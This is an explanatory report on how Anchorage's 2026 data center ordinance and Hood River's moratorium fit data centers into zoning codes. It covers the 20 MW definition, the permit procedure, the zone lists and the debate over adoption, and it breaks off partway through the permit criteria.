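# Data center land-use rules in Anchorage, Alaska, and Hood River, Oregon

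## What is a data center in zoning law, and why did the existing codes not fit?

A data center is one or more buildings that house computer servers and the power and cooling equipment they need. In spring 2026, two cities with small data center markets, Anchorage, Alaska, and Hood River, Oregon, adopted rules for data centers, though neither had a pending application for a new one. The Anchorage Assembly, the municipality's 12-member legislature, voted 10-2 for an ordinance (AO 2026-27) that makes data centers a separate land use, bars them from residential zones and requires a permit that officials can refuse. Hood River's city council voted unanimously on April 27 for a moratorium, a temporary halt to applications, which runs until December 31, 2026 while the city rewrites its zoning and development code.

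Neither city's code had an entry for data centers. This mattered because planners mostly decide whether to allow a building by looking up its use in the code, rather than judging each building on its merits.

### What the buildings hold

A data center usually includes many servers, cooling systems, possibly generators or batteries, and offices, parking and storage buildings, according to Brawley and Volland (2026) in *AO 2026-27 Clarifying the Land Use Review Process for Data Centers*, the slides the two sponsors used to explain the Anchorage ordinance to their colleagues. Nichols (2025), in *The Physical Footprint of Artificial Intelligence*, an American Planning Association guide for planners, put the smallest facilities at a few hundred to a few thousand square feet, often in a container-sized module. Colocation centers, which lease space to several tenants, average around 150,000 square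 feet. Hyperscale data centers, which usually serve a major cloud or AI company, can exceed a million square feet across a campus.

Data center projects in Alaska have so far been at the small end of that range. Must Read Alaska's *Anchorage Assembly Debates Regulations for Data Centers* (2026) describes one, at a hydroelectric plant in Cordova, as "closet-sized."

Servers draw power day and night because they must be on whenever someone requests a file or asks a chatbot a question, and because owners have reason to keep expensive chips busy. Their power draw is measured in megawatts (MW), each equal to 1,000 kilowatts. Nichols wrote that older hyperscale centers typically connected to the grid at 20 to 50 MW, while utilities now receive requests of 300 to 1,000 MW for single AI campuses. A campus drawing 300 MW continuously for a year would use about 2.6 million megawatt-hours, roughly as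 much as 250,000 American homes.

Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, which would damage the servers if it stayed in the room. Most operators remove it with some mix of air and water. A closed-loop system recirculates the same water and releases the heat elsewhere. Other systems evaporate water or discharge it warm, and at some of the largest AI sites evaporative cooling uses hundreds of thousands of gallons a day. The chillers, pumps and backup generators also make noise, much of it low and continuous, which neighbors may notice more than the building's appearance.

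Few people work in a data center once construction ends. Brawley explains in the memorandum attached to the Anchorage Assembly's *AO No. 2026-27* (2026) that the machines do the work, and the remaining staff mainly maintain and clean the building and watch the power equipment. A warehouse of the same size has people packing goods and managing stock all day.

### How a zoning code sorts land uses

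Zoning divides a city into districts and sets out which activities may go in each. In Anchorage the rules are in Title 21, the part of the municipal code that governs land use, and their core is a use table. Each row is a use, such as a dry cleaner or a freight terminal. Each column is a zone. The letter in the cell where they meet tells a developer what kind of review to expect, and the Municipality of Anchorage explains the main letters at the head of its table:

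| Cell | What it means for the developer |
|---|---|
| P | By right: no discretionary hearing, provided the project meets the written standards |
| S or M | Site plan review: officials check the design against the standards but do not ask whether the use belongs there |
| C | Conditional use: a public, case-by-case review that may attach conditions or refuse the permit |
| Blank | Prohibited in that zone |

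The important distinction here is between permitted (P) and conditional (C) uses. If a project is allowed by right, officials must approve it once the plans comply, even if they dislike it. Nichols warned that under such rules a campus that draws 100 MW can get its permit the same way as a warehouse, and that without a public hearing the neighbors may learn of it only when construction starts. Conditional use review gives neighbors notice and a chance to speak, and lets the reviewing body reject the project.

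Nichols also made a case against conditional use. Case-by-case review is slow, its outcome is hard to predict, and it can repeat work that utilities already do when they decide whether to supply a customer. He preferred measurable standards written into the code, such as a cap on sound at the property line, which a developer can read before buying land. Anchorage combined the two approaches. *Anchorage Adopts Framework for Data Centers and Energy-Intensive Uses* (2026), a summary of the adopted ordinance by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists a conditional use permit and specific standards for noise, screening and distance from homes.

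A moratorium leaves the use table unchanged but halts permitting for one class of project. The Hood River council asked for a halt to the acceptance, processing and approval of data center applications, according to Gorge Radio's *HR Council Moves Toward Moratorium On Data Center Development*. Such a halt need not affect existing buildings or pending applications. Hillsboro, a city west of Portland, exempted both when it paused data centers in July 2026 (Bartholomew, 2026, *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium*).

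### The trouble with a use that has no row

No table can list every land use. As stated in the *Unclassified Uses* chapter of one Washington city's code, "it is not possible to enumerate and classify every use". When a new use appears, officials compare it with the uses they know and choose the nearest. Nichols found that for data centers, they have often chosen warehousing, light industry or public utilities.

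The choice can last a long time. Hillsboro has 35 data centers, by the count Bartholomew cites, more than any other city in Oregon. As of June 2026, the city still classified them as "Industrial Services", and its council had only just asked staff to look into a separate category, according to the City of Hillsboro's *June 9 Special Work Session on Data Centers* (2026).

Existing codes fit data centers poorly partly because of the traits they use to classify land uses. Anchorage groups uses by traits such as the amount of activity on a site, the kind of customers, and how goods arrive and leave. By those criteria, a data center seems to barely affect its neighbors, since it has almost no traffic, no customers and very few deliveries. Its demands are on the substation and the water main, which the categories were not designed to account for.

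### Two near misses in Anchorage's earlier code

In 2025, two entries in Title 21, Anchorage's land-use code, came close to describing a large server building.

The closer term was "data processing facility". Title 21 defined this as an establishment "where electronic data is processed by employees", and gave data entry, storage, conversion, analysis and credit card transactions as examples. Must Read Alaska traced the wording to the 1990s, and it suggests an office of clerks at terminals. Brawley and Volland noted that the municipality treated the use as an office building and allowed it by right in three zones: B-3 (general business), I-1 (light industrial) and RO (residential office). A server farm also stores and analyzes data, but it does so with almost no employees, and the definition specifies processing by employees.

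Title 21's warehouse category, the other candidate, did not fit data centers either, though many look like warehouses from the street. The code described the category as the storage or movement of goods, and the specific entry for warehouse and wholesale businesses covered selling and distributing goods in bulk. Data is not goods in that sense. A planner who classified a data center as a warehouse anyway would again have treated it as a use allowed by right, this time in the industrial zones.

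So the two most likely misreadings of the code had the same result. Brawley wrote in a memorandum to the Anchorage Assembly that if "data processing facility" was the closest match, a developer could have built a data center with no review beyond structural building permits.

That reading was not certain, because Title 21 also had a procedure for uses missing from the table. The Municipality of Anchorage's *Review and Approval Procedures* (2024) describes this use classification request, which leads to findings by the director. A cautious director could have relied on the word "employees" to rule that a server farm was a different use and treat it more strictly. Even some commercial uses marked P, or allowed "by right", still need major site plan review above a certain floor area. A very large server building might have needed that review, although the reviewers would have considered its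 design and not whether it belonged there. Nobody tested any of this. Brawley counted two data centers already operating in Anchorage, both owned by telecommunications companies, but did not explain how the municipality had classified them.

Her worry was still reasonable. Under the old code, the most important decision about a large industrial project would have depended on how one official interpreted a definition written for another kind of business, and the developer would have had a respectable argument for the lenient interpretation.

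Title 21 also defined the old category, "data processing facility," without adding any standards specific to it. Many industrial uses do have such standards. The operator of a motor freight terminal, for example, must keep trucks and other motorized equipment 200 feet from residentially zoned land. A light manufacturer opening or expanding in the B-3 zone must show in advance, with an engineer's or architect's certification, that the plant will meet the municipal limits on noise, odor and emissions. General rules on design and noise would still have applied to a data center, but no one would have had to ask beforehand how loud the chillers would be or whether the utility could carry the load.

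The ordinance closes this gap by giving data centers their own row in the table, with a definition tied to electrical demand and a C under each district where they may be located.

### Hood River's silence

When the Hood River council took up the moratorium in mid-April, Councilor Doug Stepina pointed out that the city had no policies or code provisions tailored to data centers, Columbia Gorge News reported. The code as a whole was old. Planning Director Dustin Nilsen joked at the April 27 meeting that it was last updated when people considered the rotary phone modern, according to Columbia Gorge News.

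Hood River was already rewriting its whole code, and the rewrite was expected to finish by the fall, according to the meeting packet. This helps explain why the two cities chose different approaches. Anchorage could add a row to its working table, while a pause in Hood River would cover the months before the new code took effect.

### In what sense these rules were "first"

Reports on both cities say or suggest that their data center rules were a "first", a claim that should be read narrowly. Urbach (2026), in *Anchorage Blocks New Data Centers in ‘Residential Zones’*, wrote that the 10-2 vote defined a land use policy for data centers "for the first time" within the city limits. That is correct, but only because it is limited to Anchorage. The sponsors never presented the idea as new, and Brawley's memorandum includes a table of places that already had zoning approaches to data centers: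 Fairfax, Loudoun and Prince William counties and the city of Harrisonburg in Virginia, and Chandler and Mesa in Arizona. Chandler's ordinance dates from 2022, according to Nichols, and the City of Mesa (2025) introduced its own in July 2025.

The sponsors wrote on their slides that one goal was to act "before the first project application shows up in Anchorage". They had in mind Loudoun County, where officials tightened the rules after many data centers had gone up. Hood River's councilors had the same aim.

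Bartholomew called Hillsboro the first city in Oregon to enact a data center moratorium and wrote that no other city in the state had one. But Hillsboro's council voted on July 27, 2026, three months after Hood River's, so Hood River was first unless its measure does not count as a moratorium under state law. Bartholomew also noted that some Oregon cities already ban data centers through their codes, so Hood River may have been the first to pause data center development, but it was not the first to keep data centers out.

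## How did Anchorage adopt its ordinance, and who objected?

Anna Brawley, the Assembly's vice chair, introduced the data center ordinance on February 17, 2026, as its only sponsor. Daniel Volland, who represented North Anchorage, signed on the following week, according to the Anchorage Assembly's press release *Members Brawley, Volland Propose New Land Use Regulations for Data Centers* (February 25, 2026). The Assembly passed the ordinance in March by 10 votes to 2.

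The two sponsors had somewhat different concerns. Brawley, who served on an energy and environment committee of the National League of Cities, stressed noise and the load data centers put on water, sewer and electric utilities. Volland's concerns began with energy shortages and rising utility costs on the Railbelt, the connected grid that runs from Fairbanks through Anchorage to the Kenai Peninsula. He called the possible economic benefits exciting, but wanted rules in place because data centers would also burden the community.

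Members spent nearly two hours on the draft at a work session on February 27, Must Read Alaska reported. Much of the discussion went beyond zoning. Several members asked whether data centers should have to invest in renewable energy, help pay for infrastructure or sign community benefit agreements, which promise money, jobs or other benefits to people nearby. Supporters pointed to the property tax the city could collect on the buildings and on millions of dollars' worth of servers. Speakers also repeatedly noted how few permanent jobs the city could expect.

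The main question about the ordinance's text was about its 20 MW threshold, which the sponsors had taken from a pending state bill. According to Citizen Portal's *Anchorage Assembly reviews ordinance* (2026), an AI-written summary of the session, Assembly member Zac Johnson asked whether the number of servers would measure a data center's size better than electrical demand. Brawley answered that server counts vary and that companies may keep such details private.

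The municipal clerk scheduled a public hearing for the evening of March 3. Must Read Alaska expected testimony to shape the final version, but neither Urbach nor the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine described any testimony or amendments. All 12 members voted, and Urbach reported the 10-2 tally without naming the two who voted no or giving their reasons.

Any amendments that passed did not change the draft's main provisions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, the adopted ordinance kept the February draft's 20 MW threshold that Johnson had asked about, the dividing line of 2,000 servers between small and large facilities, and the setback of about 200 feet.

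### The date of the vote

Davis Wright Tremaine dates the adoption to Friday, March 27, 2026, but the Assembly holds its regular meetings on Tuesdays. *Chair Constant Report Archive* (Constant, 2026), a collection of the Assembly chair's opening remarks from that spring's regular meetings, has entries for March 3 and March 24, then none until April 14. On March 24, Constant told members that any business left unfinished that night would go to the April 14 meeting or to a special meeting on April 22. He probably would have mentioned a meeting three days later if he had expected one.

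The vote took place in March, since an online column of April 5 placed it "last month". That leaves March 3, the night of the scheduled hearing, and March 24. The later date is more likely because it is close to the law firm's date of March 27, which may be the day the municipality signed or posted the document, though this is a guess. None of Constant's remarks mention the ordinance, so they don't help establish the date. The ordinance took five weeks from introduction to adoption if the Assembly voted on March 24, or two weeks if it voted on March 3.

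### Skipping the Planning and Zoning Commission

Either schedule was fast for a zoning change. Amendments to Title 21 normally go to the Planning and Zoning Commission, a panel of appointed residents, before the Assembly acts. The code also requires 21 days of published notice. The draft waived both, leaving only the shorter notice that the city charter requires. The Municipality of Anchorage posted its *Notice of Municipal Assembly Public Hearings Ordinance No. AO 2026-27* (2026) on February 18, 13 days before the hearing.

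Brawley gave two reasons for the waiver in her February memorandum. By the work session she and Volland had four, which Brawley and Volland listed on their last slide:

1. Data centers were a new use, and the sponsors were drawing on precedents from other communities.
2. The ordinance fitted that use into the existing code without altering the review process or affecting other uses.
3. Companies were already building data centers elsewhere in the country and in Alaska, so Anchorage had a chance to act early.
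4. The commission had several months of projects waiting, and the ordinance would not have come back until much later in the year.

The novelty of data centers is a weak reason to skip a commission's review, because a commission can contribute more when the city is writing rules for an unfamiliar kind of building than when it is adjusting familiar rules. Brawley adapted some of her text from model language published by the Urban Land Institute, a membership body for real estate and land-use professionals. Borrowing helps, but someone still had to check that the standards suited Anchorage.

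The second reason is mostly right. The ordinance added a row to the use table and required applicants to go through an existing permit process. But owners of commercial and industrial land lost the chance to argue that they could build a data center by right.

The commission's backlog mattered only if an application might arrive during the delay. Nobody had filed one, and Brawley wrote in the memorandum attached to the Anchorage Assembly's draft that a hyperscale center was unlikely in Anchorage "given the current economics". But she worried about what would happen if she was wrong. Loudoun County, Virginia, tightened its rules late and had to let existing data centers keep their old rights, which Brawley thought would create lasting unfairness between owners who built early and those who came later. One application filed during a long commission review could have left Anchorage with the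 same problem on a smaller scale.

That is a fair argument for moving quickly. But instead of skipping the commission, the Assembly could have considered a short pause on applications, as Hood River did that April, and used the time for the ordinary review.

The review would have added a second public hearing and a written analysis by planning staff before the vote instead of after it. In March 2026 the commission considered an unrelated Title 21 amendment, on land use in the ski town of Girdwood. Staff told commissioners that state and municipal agencies had reviewed the proposal without objection, according to Citizen Portal's *Commission backs Chapter 9 update to align with Girdwood plan* (2026), another AI-written summary. A similar round of comments on the data center ordinance could have let utility operators assess the 20 MW threshold, and it might have caught drafting errors. For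 example, the sentence in the February draft that asks the Planning Department for further research is missing a verb: the Assembly "requests the Planning Department on other communities' use standards".

The commission will also have to apply the rules by hearing the conditional use applications that the ordinance requires, deciding whether a site needs more screening, and weighing the evidence if the wastewater utility predicts harm. Before the Assembly adopted these standards, it would have been useful to ask the commissioners whether they could work with them.

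A planning commission can also change a proposal's direction. In October 2026, the planning commission in Sitka, in southeast Alaska, considered allowing data centers by conditional use permit. After hearing from the public, it voted 4-0 to recommend a ban in every zone, according to Alaska News' *Sitka planners recommend banning data centers in every zone, not by permit* (2026). The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Planners Vote Down Data Centers for Now* (2026) described the aim as keeping data centers out until the city had proper protections. Anchorage's commissioners might have wanted stricter rules, looser rules or no changes.

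The draft still asked the Planning Department to study what other communities do and to send a brief report, with recommendations, to the commission, the mayor and the Assembly. Anchorage therefore had rules before it had the study, the reverse of the usual order. This is reasonable if the Assembly revisits the ordinance once the report arrives, but the draft set no deadline for the report and did not commit the Assembly to act on it.

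### The charge that Anchorage was "closed for business"

Before the vote, people on social media accused the Assembly of trying to block economic development. Brawley responded at the work session. According to Citizen Portal's summary, she said members were considering how the land-use code should deal with effects on residents and other users, and that the process would give neighbors notice and a chance to comment.

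The *Anchorage Daily News* then published an editorial arguing against the ordinance on economic grounds. This report takes the editorial's wording from a hostile reply, *It's not smart* (Spenaardvark, 2026), a pseudonymous column on the Alaska Landmine website. An opponent therefore chose the quotations and may have left out the editors' better points.

The editors argued that Anchorage was regulating an industry that had not fully arrived. Guardrails might be a good idea one day, they wrote, "but we shouldn't be setting up roadblocks before the first truck even arrives". They believed that outside investors were watching Alaska and that other states were moving ahead while Alaskans debated hypotheticals. The city, they wrote, was "proposing unnecessary restrictions that tell the world we're closed for business". They conceded that data centers use a lot of electricity but replied that most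 important industries do too.

The state's US representative, Nick Begich, made a broader version of this argument in the same newspaper. In *How Alaska can use our energy advantage*, an opinion piece about Alaska as a whole, he warned that the state could "regulate too early" and end up watching a major economic shift from outside. But the Anchorage Daily News also published a commentary by Roger Kaye, a conservationist, who wanted a cautious and transparent approach before officials approved any large project, according to the Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *Alaska needs a thoughtful approach to AI and data centers*.

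Spenaardvark replied that the editors had attacked the ordinance without describing it. The column lists three of its provisions, which ban data centers in residential areas, require machinery to be enclosed to limit noise, and require utilities to check power capacity before approval. According to Spenaardvark, the editors did not say which of these they wanted to remove. They also offered no evidence that any company wanted to build at scale in Anchorage, where energy and living costs are high and infrastructure is limited.

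This is a good reply to the editorial as quoted. Even supporters of data centers in Alaska accept some of these controls. Kevin J. McCabe's *What is a data center* argues for pairing a data center with its own coal and biomass plant, and it treats setbacks and noise control as standard industrial practice.

But Spenaardvark's list omits the provision most likely to bother an investor, the conditional use permit. A company can budget for walls around its generators more easily than for a public hearing at which commissioners may refuse the project after it has paid for land options, engineering and a noise study. Davis Wright Tremaine advised developers to allow time for this discretionary review, and added that the prospect of further rules created some uncertainty. The editors could have answered Spenaardvark's question by building their case on the permit. They could have supported the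 noise and setback rules and asked the Assembly to approve any project that met them.

The city's record gives little reason to think that would have brought more investment. Until March 2026, a developer could plausibly have claimed the right to build a large data center by right, yet nobody had applied to build one. The old code was not especially attractive to developers either, because they could not be sure how officials would classify a project. The city can refuse the new permit, but companies can read in advance what they have to submit.

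Three months after the vote, Davis Wright Tremaine's *After Local Zoning* (2026) examined what was holding back the data center industry in Alaska. The law firm, which advises data center developers and would have reason to warn them about a hostile city, described the ordinance as a clearer regulatory pathway. It was more concerned about fiber-optic connections. Large cloud companies want several independent routes so that one cut cable does not take them offline, and recent outages had affected parts of Alaska's undersea network. The firm also questioned whether the state had enough trained workers.

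Other parts of Alaska also seemed open to data centers. In the same month as the Anchorage vote, the assembly of the Matanuska-Susitna Borough, Anchorage's neighbor to the north, voted 6-1 to override its mayor's veto of a plan to help a private company find a partner for a large data center or other high-tech facility on borough land, according to Alaska Public Media's *Assembly overrides veto, advances data center-related partnership* (2026). In May the state issued a preliminary finding in favor of leasing about a square mile near the Dalton Highway to Stak Energy, an Alaska company that wants to build a gas-powered campus on the North Slope. Neither project had reached construction, and an Arctic campus with its own gas supply is weak evidence of demand for sites in a city.

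The borough's plan gives the editors' worry some support. A developer put off by Anchorage's hearing could look for a site a short drive away. Anchorage would then lose the property tax, and if the building drew its power from the Railbelt grid, the city's residents would still share that grid with it. A local zoning rule cannot prevent this, which is a reason to want state rules on power as well. The state had none by the summer. The main data center bill, SB 250, passed the Senate on May 16 and died in a House committee.

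Waiting, as the editors advised, also carried the risk that the first large data center would escape any rules written in response to it. The quoted passages do not address that risk. Given that risk, and with no sign that the old code had attracted anyone, the Assembly had the better argument on timing. It is harder to say whether the Assembly needed a permit that officials can refuse or could have relied on fixed standards.

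### What the Alaska Center had asked for

A month before Brawley introduced the ordinance, the Alaska Center, a nonprofit that campaigns for clean air and water, published a white paper listing what Alaskans should find out about any proposed data center. *Data Centers on Our Terms* (2026) responded to state officials' efforts to attract companies such as Meta, Amazon and Microsoft.

The Center mainly wanted developers to disclose how much water and energy they would need, where both would come from, and how much of the water they would return to its source. It also wanted to know who would pay for new power plants and transmission lines. It cited an estimate that fewer than a third of data centers track their water use, since nobody requires them to, while a medium-sized one can consume 300,000 gallons a day, about as much as 1,000 households. Without a project's water figures, a town cannot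 plan for a drought or for the next large customer.

The Center also wrote in its white paper that a "right-sized" data center could, in the best case, help strengthen the grid. Warmer winters and people moving away have reduced demand on the Railbelt, leaving fewer customers to share its fixed costs. The *Daily News* editors made a similar point when they called growth "an economy of scale solution". Unlike the editors, the Center wanted answers from the developer before anyone approved a project. It also reserved the right to oppose any proposal.

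Urbach noted that the ordinance included disclosure requirements for water and energy capacity, but that does not show that the white paper caused them. Brawley's memorandum lists sources including the American Planning Association, the National League of Cities and the Urban Land Institute, but not the Alaska Center. Utility statements were also already common advice to local governments.

The February draft did not require developers to answer several of the Center's questions, including who would get power first in a shortage, whether Alaskans would get the jobs, and what those jobs would pay. The Center also wanted developers to be prepared to abandon a project if the community did not consent. Under the ordinance, residents can testify against a project, but the commission decides.

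## Which facilities does Anchorage's ordinance cover, and where may they be built?

A project goes to the planning commission only if it meets the ordinance's narrow definition of a data center. In the Anchorage Assembly's February 17 draft, a data center is one or more facilities that house computer servers "for processing and storing data" and need at least 20 MW of electricity at peak operation. The draft also describes data centers as having "minimal onsite human activity during normal operations". Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the adopted ordinance includes the 20 MW figure but not the detailed wording, which the Assembly may have amended.

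The 20 MW threshold applies to the peak demand of the whole facility, including chillers, fans and lights as well as servers. A building that averages 15 MW but reaches 20 MW on a hot afternoon is therefore covered. The rule applies regardless of the power source, so a data center that burned gas in its own turbines would still need a permit, though it would not need the letter from the electric utility. A facility running at 20 MW all year would use about 175,000 megawatt-hours, roughly as much as 17,000 American homes.

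The sentence about human activity doesn't specify a number of workers, and the definition allows a data center to include offices. That sentence probably describes the use rather than setting a test, since a developer could otherwise avoid the ordinance by adding office staff.

The phrase "processing and storing" is more open to dispute. A cryptocurrency mine runs calculations constantly but stores very little, so its owner could argue that it meets only half of the definition. The ordinance's title mentions "similar energy-intensive facilities", but the draft defines only data centers and leaves the others to the Planning Department's study.

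### When several buildings count as one

The draft could keep a developer from avoiding the 20 MW threshold by splitting a project into smaller buildings. Buildings and equipment in different places "may be considered single facility" if they serve the same purpose and the same entity owns or operates them. Three 8 MW buildings on three lots could then count as one 24 MW data center.

The words "owned or operated" make the clause harder to evade. If three companies each owned a building and hired one firm to run all three buildings, the municipality could still add up the load. It would have more trouble with three sister companies that each owned and ran one building, because the draft refers to "the same entity" and does not mention affiliates or a common parent.

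The draft also sets no maximum distance between the buildings and does not name the official who decides. The word "may" gives that official discretion, which is useful when two server rooms on opposite sides of the city merely share an owner, but a developer cannot be sure in advance how the official will decide.

The ordinance is less clear about projects built in phases. Must Read Alaska reported that it "mandates holistic review of multi-phase or multi-parcel projects", but the draft mentions phases only in its rules for the noise study, which must cover the final buildout. A company that planned 15 MW now and another 15 MW in five years could claim that the first phase needs no permit. The municipality's best reply would be that "peak operation" means the peak of the finished project.

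### The line at 2,000 servers

The draft calls a data center "small" if it has fewer than 2,000 servers and "large" if it has 2,000 or more. The rules are somewhat lighter for small ones. They need less landscaping next to homes, and the planning director may waive the 200-foot setback for them.

The two thresholds are poorly matched. A small data center must reach 20 MW with fewer than 2,000 servers, so each server must account for more than 10 kilowatts (kW) on average, including cooling.

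Ordinary servers use far less power, mostly a few hundred watts each. Even allowing 1 kW per server, including cooling, 2,000 of them would need 2 MW, a tenth of the threshold. Only a large conventional data center, with 20,000 servers or more, would therefore fall under the ordinance.

AI servers can draw 10 kW. Nvidia rates its DGX H100, a server with eight AI chips, at up to about 10.2 kW, and the later DGX B200 at about 14.3 kW. If cooling and other equipment add a fifth, each B200 accounts for about 17 kW. A building would then cross the 20 MW threshold with fewer than 1,200 servers and could grow to about 34 MW before it counted as large. In practice, only dense AI facilities can qualify as small, and they are probably not what most residents would picture as a small data center.

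The draft does not define a server either, which is a problem for newer AI equipment. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a cabinet of 72 chips that work as one machine, spread over 18 removable computing trays, and it draws around 120 kW. With the same allowance for cooling, a 20 MW building would hold about 140 cabinets or 2,500 trays, so it would count as small if a server means a cabinet but large if it means a tray.

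The sponsors seem to have had other buildings in mind. Brawley and Volland's slide "Data centers can be large or small" used the center in Cordova as its example of a small one, but Anchorage's definition does not count that facility as a data center. The Cordova center uses 170 kW, according to Petersburg Municipal Power and Light (2026), the electric utility of a town in southeast Alaska. It would take almost 120 facilities of that size to reach 20 MW. The center's operator, Greensparc, plans a new one of up to 1.5 MW.

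A likely explanation, though only a guess, is that the sponsors meant the server count to separate buildings like Cordova's from hyperscale campuses, and that the 20 MW minimum then excluded the smaller buildings from the ordinance. Dividing them by megawatts would have avoided the mismatch and been easier to check, since the draft requires applicants to document peak demand but not the number of servers.

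### Could a 19 MW project avoid the permit?

Suppose a company with no other sites in the city proposes a 19 MW building with a handful of staff. The building falls 1 MW short of the definition, so the new row in the use table does not apply. The draft also keeps the older category, "data processing facility", with its definition unchanged. The company could therefore argue that this by-right category is the closest match, which is the argument that originally worried Brawley.

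As under the old code, the planning director could rule that a nearly empty building is not one where employees process data. The project would then have to go through a use classification request.

The ordinance has probably made the company's case a little stronger. Assembly members knew about the gap in the old code and chose a definition that starts at 20 MW, so a lawyer could argue that they meant to leave smaller projects under the old rules. The opposing lawyer would answer that the Assembly never changed the word "employees". A careful developer would ask for a written ruling before buying land.

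If the ruling favored the company, a building that uses as much electricity as about 16,000 homes could open without a public hearing on its location, a letter from the electric utility, or the 200-foot setback. The municipality's general noise limits would still apply.

The 19 MW building's demand could later pass 20 MW without any new construction, because operators replace servers every few years, often with models that draw more power. The building would then meet the definition of a data center. Under Title 21, approval of one use authorizes only that use, so the owner would presumably need a conditional use permit, and could not get one in a zone that excludes data centers. But the draft does not require owners to report their demand after opening, so the municipality might not find out that the building had passed the threshold.

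Some Assembly members saw part of this problem at the February 27 work session and suggested lowering the threshold, or adding a server count to it, to prevent loopholes, Must Read Alaska reported. The 20 MW figure came from a state bill, House Bill 259, according to Citizen Portal's summary of the session. Brawley's memorandum describes the bill as an attempt to define how data centers interact with utilities and communities, with energy needs as the main concern.

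A figure from a bill about electricity supply may not suit a zoning code. A utility may reasonably reserve its special procedures for customers large enough to strain the grid, but neighbors care more about how loud the chillers are and how close they stand. A 5 MW building with badly placed equipment can disturb them more than a 25 MW building behind a wall.

Defining a data center as any facility with at least 2,000 servers would have brought far more buildings under the ordinance, including conventional centers of 1 or 2 MW, some of which cause little trouble. Brawley's objection that companies may keep their server counts private is also reasonable, although it applies equally to the line she kept between small and large data centers. A lower power threshold, perhaps 5 MW, would have closed more of the gap with less difficulty.

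The Assembly did not change the threshold, and in April Petersburg Municipal Power and Light told its customers that Anchorage's new law regulates data centers above 20 MW.

### How the residential ban works

The draft prohibits data centers in residential zones by leaving those zones blank in the use table's new row for data centers, rather than by stating the ban in a sentence. The commission could not approve a data center there, however quiet it was or far from the nearest house. The owner would have to persuade the Assembly to rezone the land or change the table.

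Anchorage's ordinance ended developers' by-right claim to build data processing facilities in business and industrial zones. It changed the rules least in residential zones, the subject of Urbach's headline, "Anchorage Blocks New Data Centers in 'Residential Zones'". The old code allowed these facilities by right in three zones, none of them an ordinary residential zone, so a developer who wanted to put a server building among houses would have had a weak case before March 2026 too.

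### Which zones allow a data center?

Anchorage has several use tables because the municipality covers much more than the city itself. The draft amends the tables for the Anchorage Bowl (the main urban area), Girdwood, and Chugiak-Eagle River (a group of communities to the northeast). It also amends an older version of Title 21. The heading of that version's zoning chapter says it expired on December 31, 2015, but the old rules still govern some properties that the municipality has not yet rezoned.

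| Area | Where a data center is a conditional use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anchorage Bowl | Industrial zones, the port, the airport, and public lands and institutions (PLI) | Brawley and Volland; Must Read Alaska, both before the vote |
| Girdwood | Certain nonresidential zones, not named | Memorandum with the Anchorage Assembly's draft |
| Chugiak-Eagle River | Certain nonresidential zones, not named | Memorandum with the Anchorage Assembly's draft |
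| Land under the old code | Light industrial (I-1), heavy industrial (I-2) and rural industrial (I-3) | Text of the Anchorage Assembly's draft |

The tables do not apply to every parcel. A master plan sets the allowed uses in parts of Girdwood, and a planned community district can set them in Chugiak-Eagle River. Downtown Anchorage has its own chapter of Title 21, which the draft does not amend, so a data center there would still be an unlisted use.

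Accounts disagree about where the ordinance allows data centers in the Anchorage Bowl. After the vote, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that it limits them to "commercial and industrial zoning districts", and Urbach wrote the same. Before the vote, the sponsors' slides and reports on the work session gave the list in the table, which has no commercial zones. The difference matters most to owners of land in the general business (B-3) zone, who can apply for a permit under the law firm's version but cannot build a data center under the sponsors' version.

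The sponsors' list is more likely to be right, at least for the draft. It names particular places and includes the port, the airport and PLI land on the grounds that a data center might share a site with another facility there. The old-code amendments also support this list, since they add data centers to three industrial districts and no commercial ones. Urbach's article adds little independent support for the other version, because it cites the law firm and links to the firm's copy of the ordinance.

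"Commercial and industrial" also doesn't fully describe the sponsors' list, because the list includes PLI land, which is neither. The port does fit, since an earlier Municipality of Anchorage draft of the code groups marine industrial land with the other industrial districts. The law firm may have used the phrase loosely to mean "nonresidential", or the Assembly may have added commercial zones in March.

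The letters for each zone are in three exhibits to the ordinance, A for the Bowl, B for Girdwood and C for Chugiak-Eagle River, but the draft on the municipality's website does not include the exhibits. The municipality's online code also had no entry for data centers that spring, even in a version that included a May 1 amendment. Anyone planning to build on B-3 land should get the adopted exhibit from the Planning Department before relying on either account.

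### Data centers already in Anchorage

The ordinance probably doesn't affect Anchorage's existing data centers. Brawley counted two, while Davis Wright Tremaine counted one colocation center of any size and no hyperscale ones. Neither gave the buildings' electrical demand, but a facility below 20 MW is outside the definition and keeps its existing classification.

The draft has no clause protecting data centers that opened before the ordinance, so the owner of an existing center above 20 MW would depend on Title 21's general chapter on nonconformities, which are uses and structures that were lawful when they began but do not meet newer rules. Zoning codes normally let these continue but limit how far they can expand. In October 2025 the Assembly gave owners more flexibility to rebuild or rehabilitate nonconforming structures, according to the Municipality of Anchorage's *Title 21 & Land Use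 Updates Page* (2025).

An existing owner could become subject to the ordinance by expanding. If a telecommunications company with a 6 MW data center built a 15 MW one across town, neither would reach 20 MW alone, but the municipality could treat them as a single 21 MW data center and require a permit.

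## What must a developer show to get a permit in Anchorage?

Suppose a company wants to build a 30 MW data center on light industrial land in Anchorage, next to a residential street. It would buy power, water and sewer service from the local utilities. A project that size needs a conditional use permit, so the company must persuade the Planning and Zoning Commission that the building is suitable for the site.

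The Anchorage Assembly's February 17 draft sets out what a developer must build and file. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the adopted ordinance outlines the same requirements, including screening, setbacks and proof of utility capacity. The summary does not mention a clause in the draft that gives the wastewater utility unusual influence over the decision, so an applicant should check whether the signed version includes it.

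### From application to hearing

The ordinance uses Title 21's existing conditional use procedure. The company would normally start with a pre-application conference, where municipal staff explain the rules, and a community meeting, where it presents the project to neighbors. After the company applies, staff check that the application is complete, refer it to other agencies and write a report for the commission. The Municipality of Anchorage sets out these steps in its chapter on procedures.

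The commission then holds a public hearing. Title 21 provides for published notice, letters to nearby owners and a sign on the property. The Assembly waived the 21-day published notice only for the ordinance itself, so neighbors of a proposed data center should get more warning than the two weeks between the ordinance's introduction and its scheduled hearing.

The commission decides by the criteria in section 21.03.080D, which in substance ask whether the project:

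- fits the comprehensive plan (the city's long-range plan for growth), the purpose of the zone and the standards for that particular use
- has a site large enough for the building and for any measures that protect neighbors
- is compatible with neighboring uses in scale, design, noise and lighting, and leaves their owners able to use their land as the zone allows
- has adequate roads, water, sewers, and fire and police protection
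- mitigates or offsets significant adverse impacts as far as feasible

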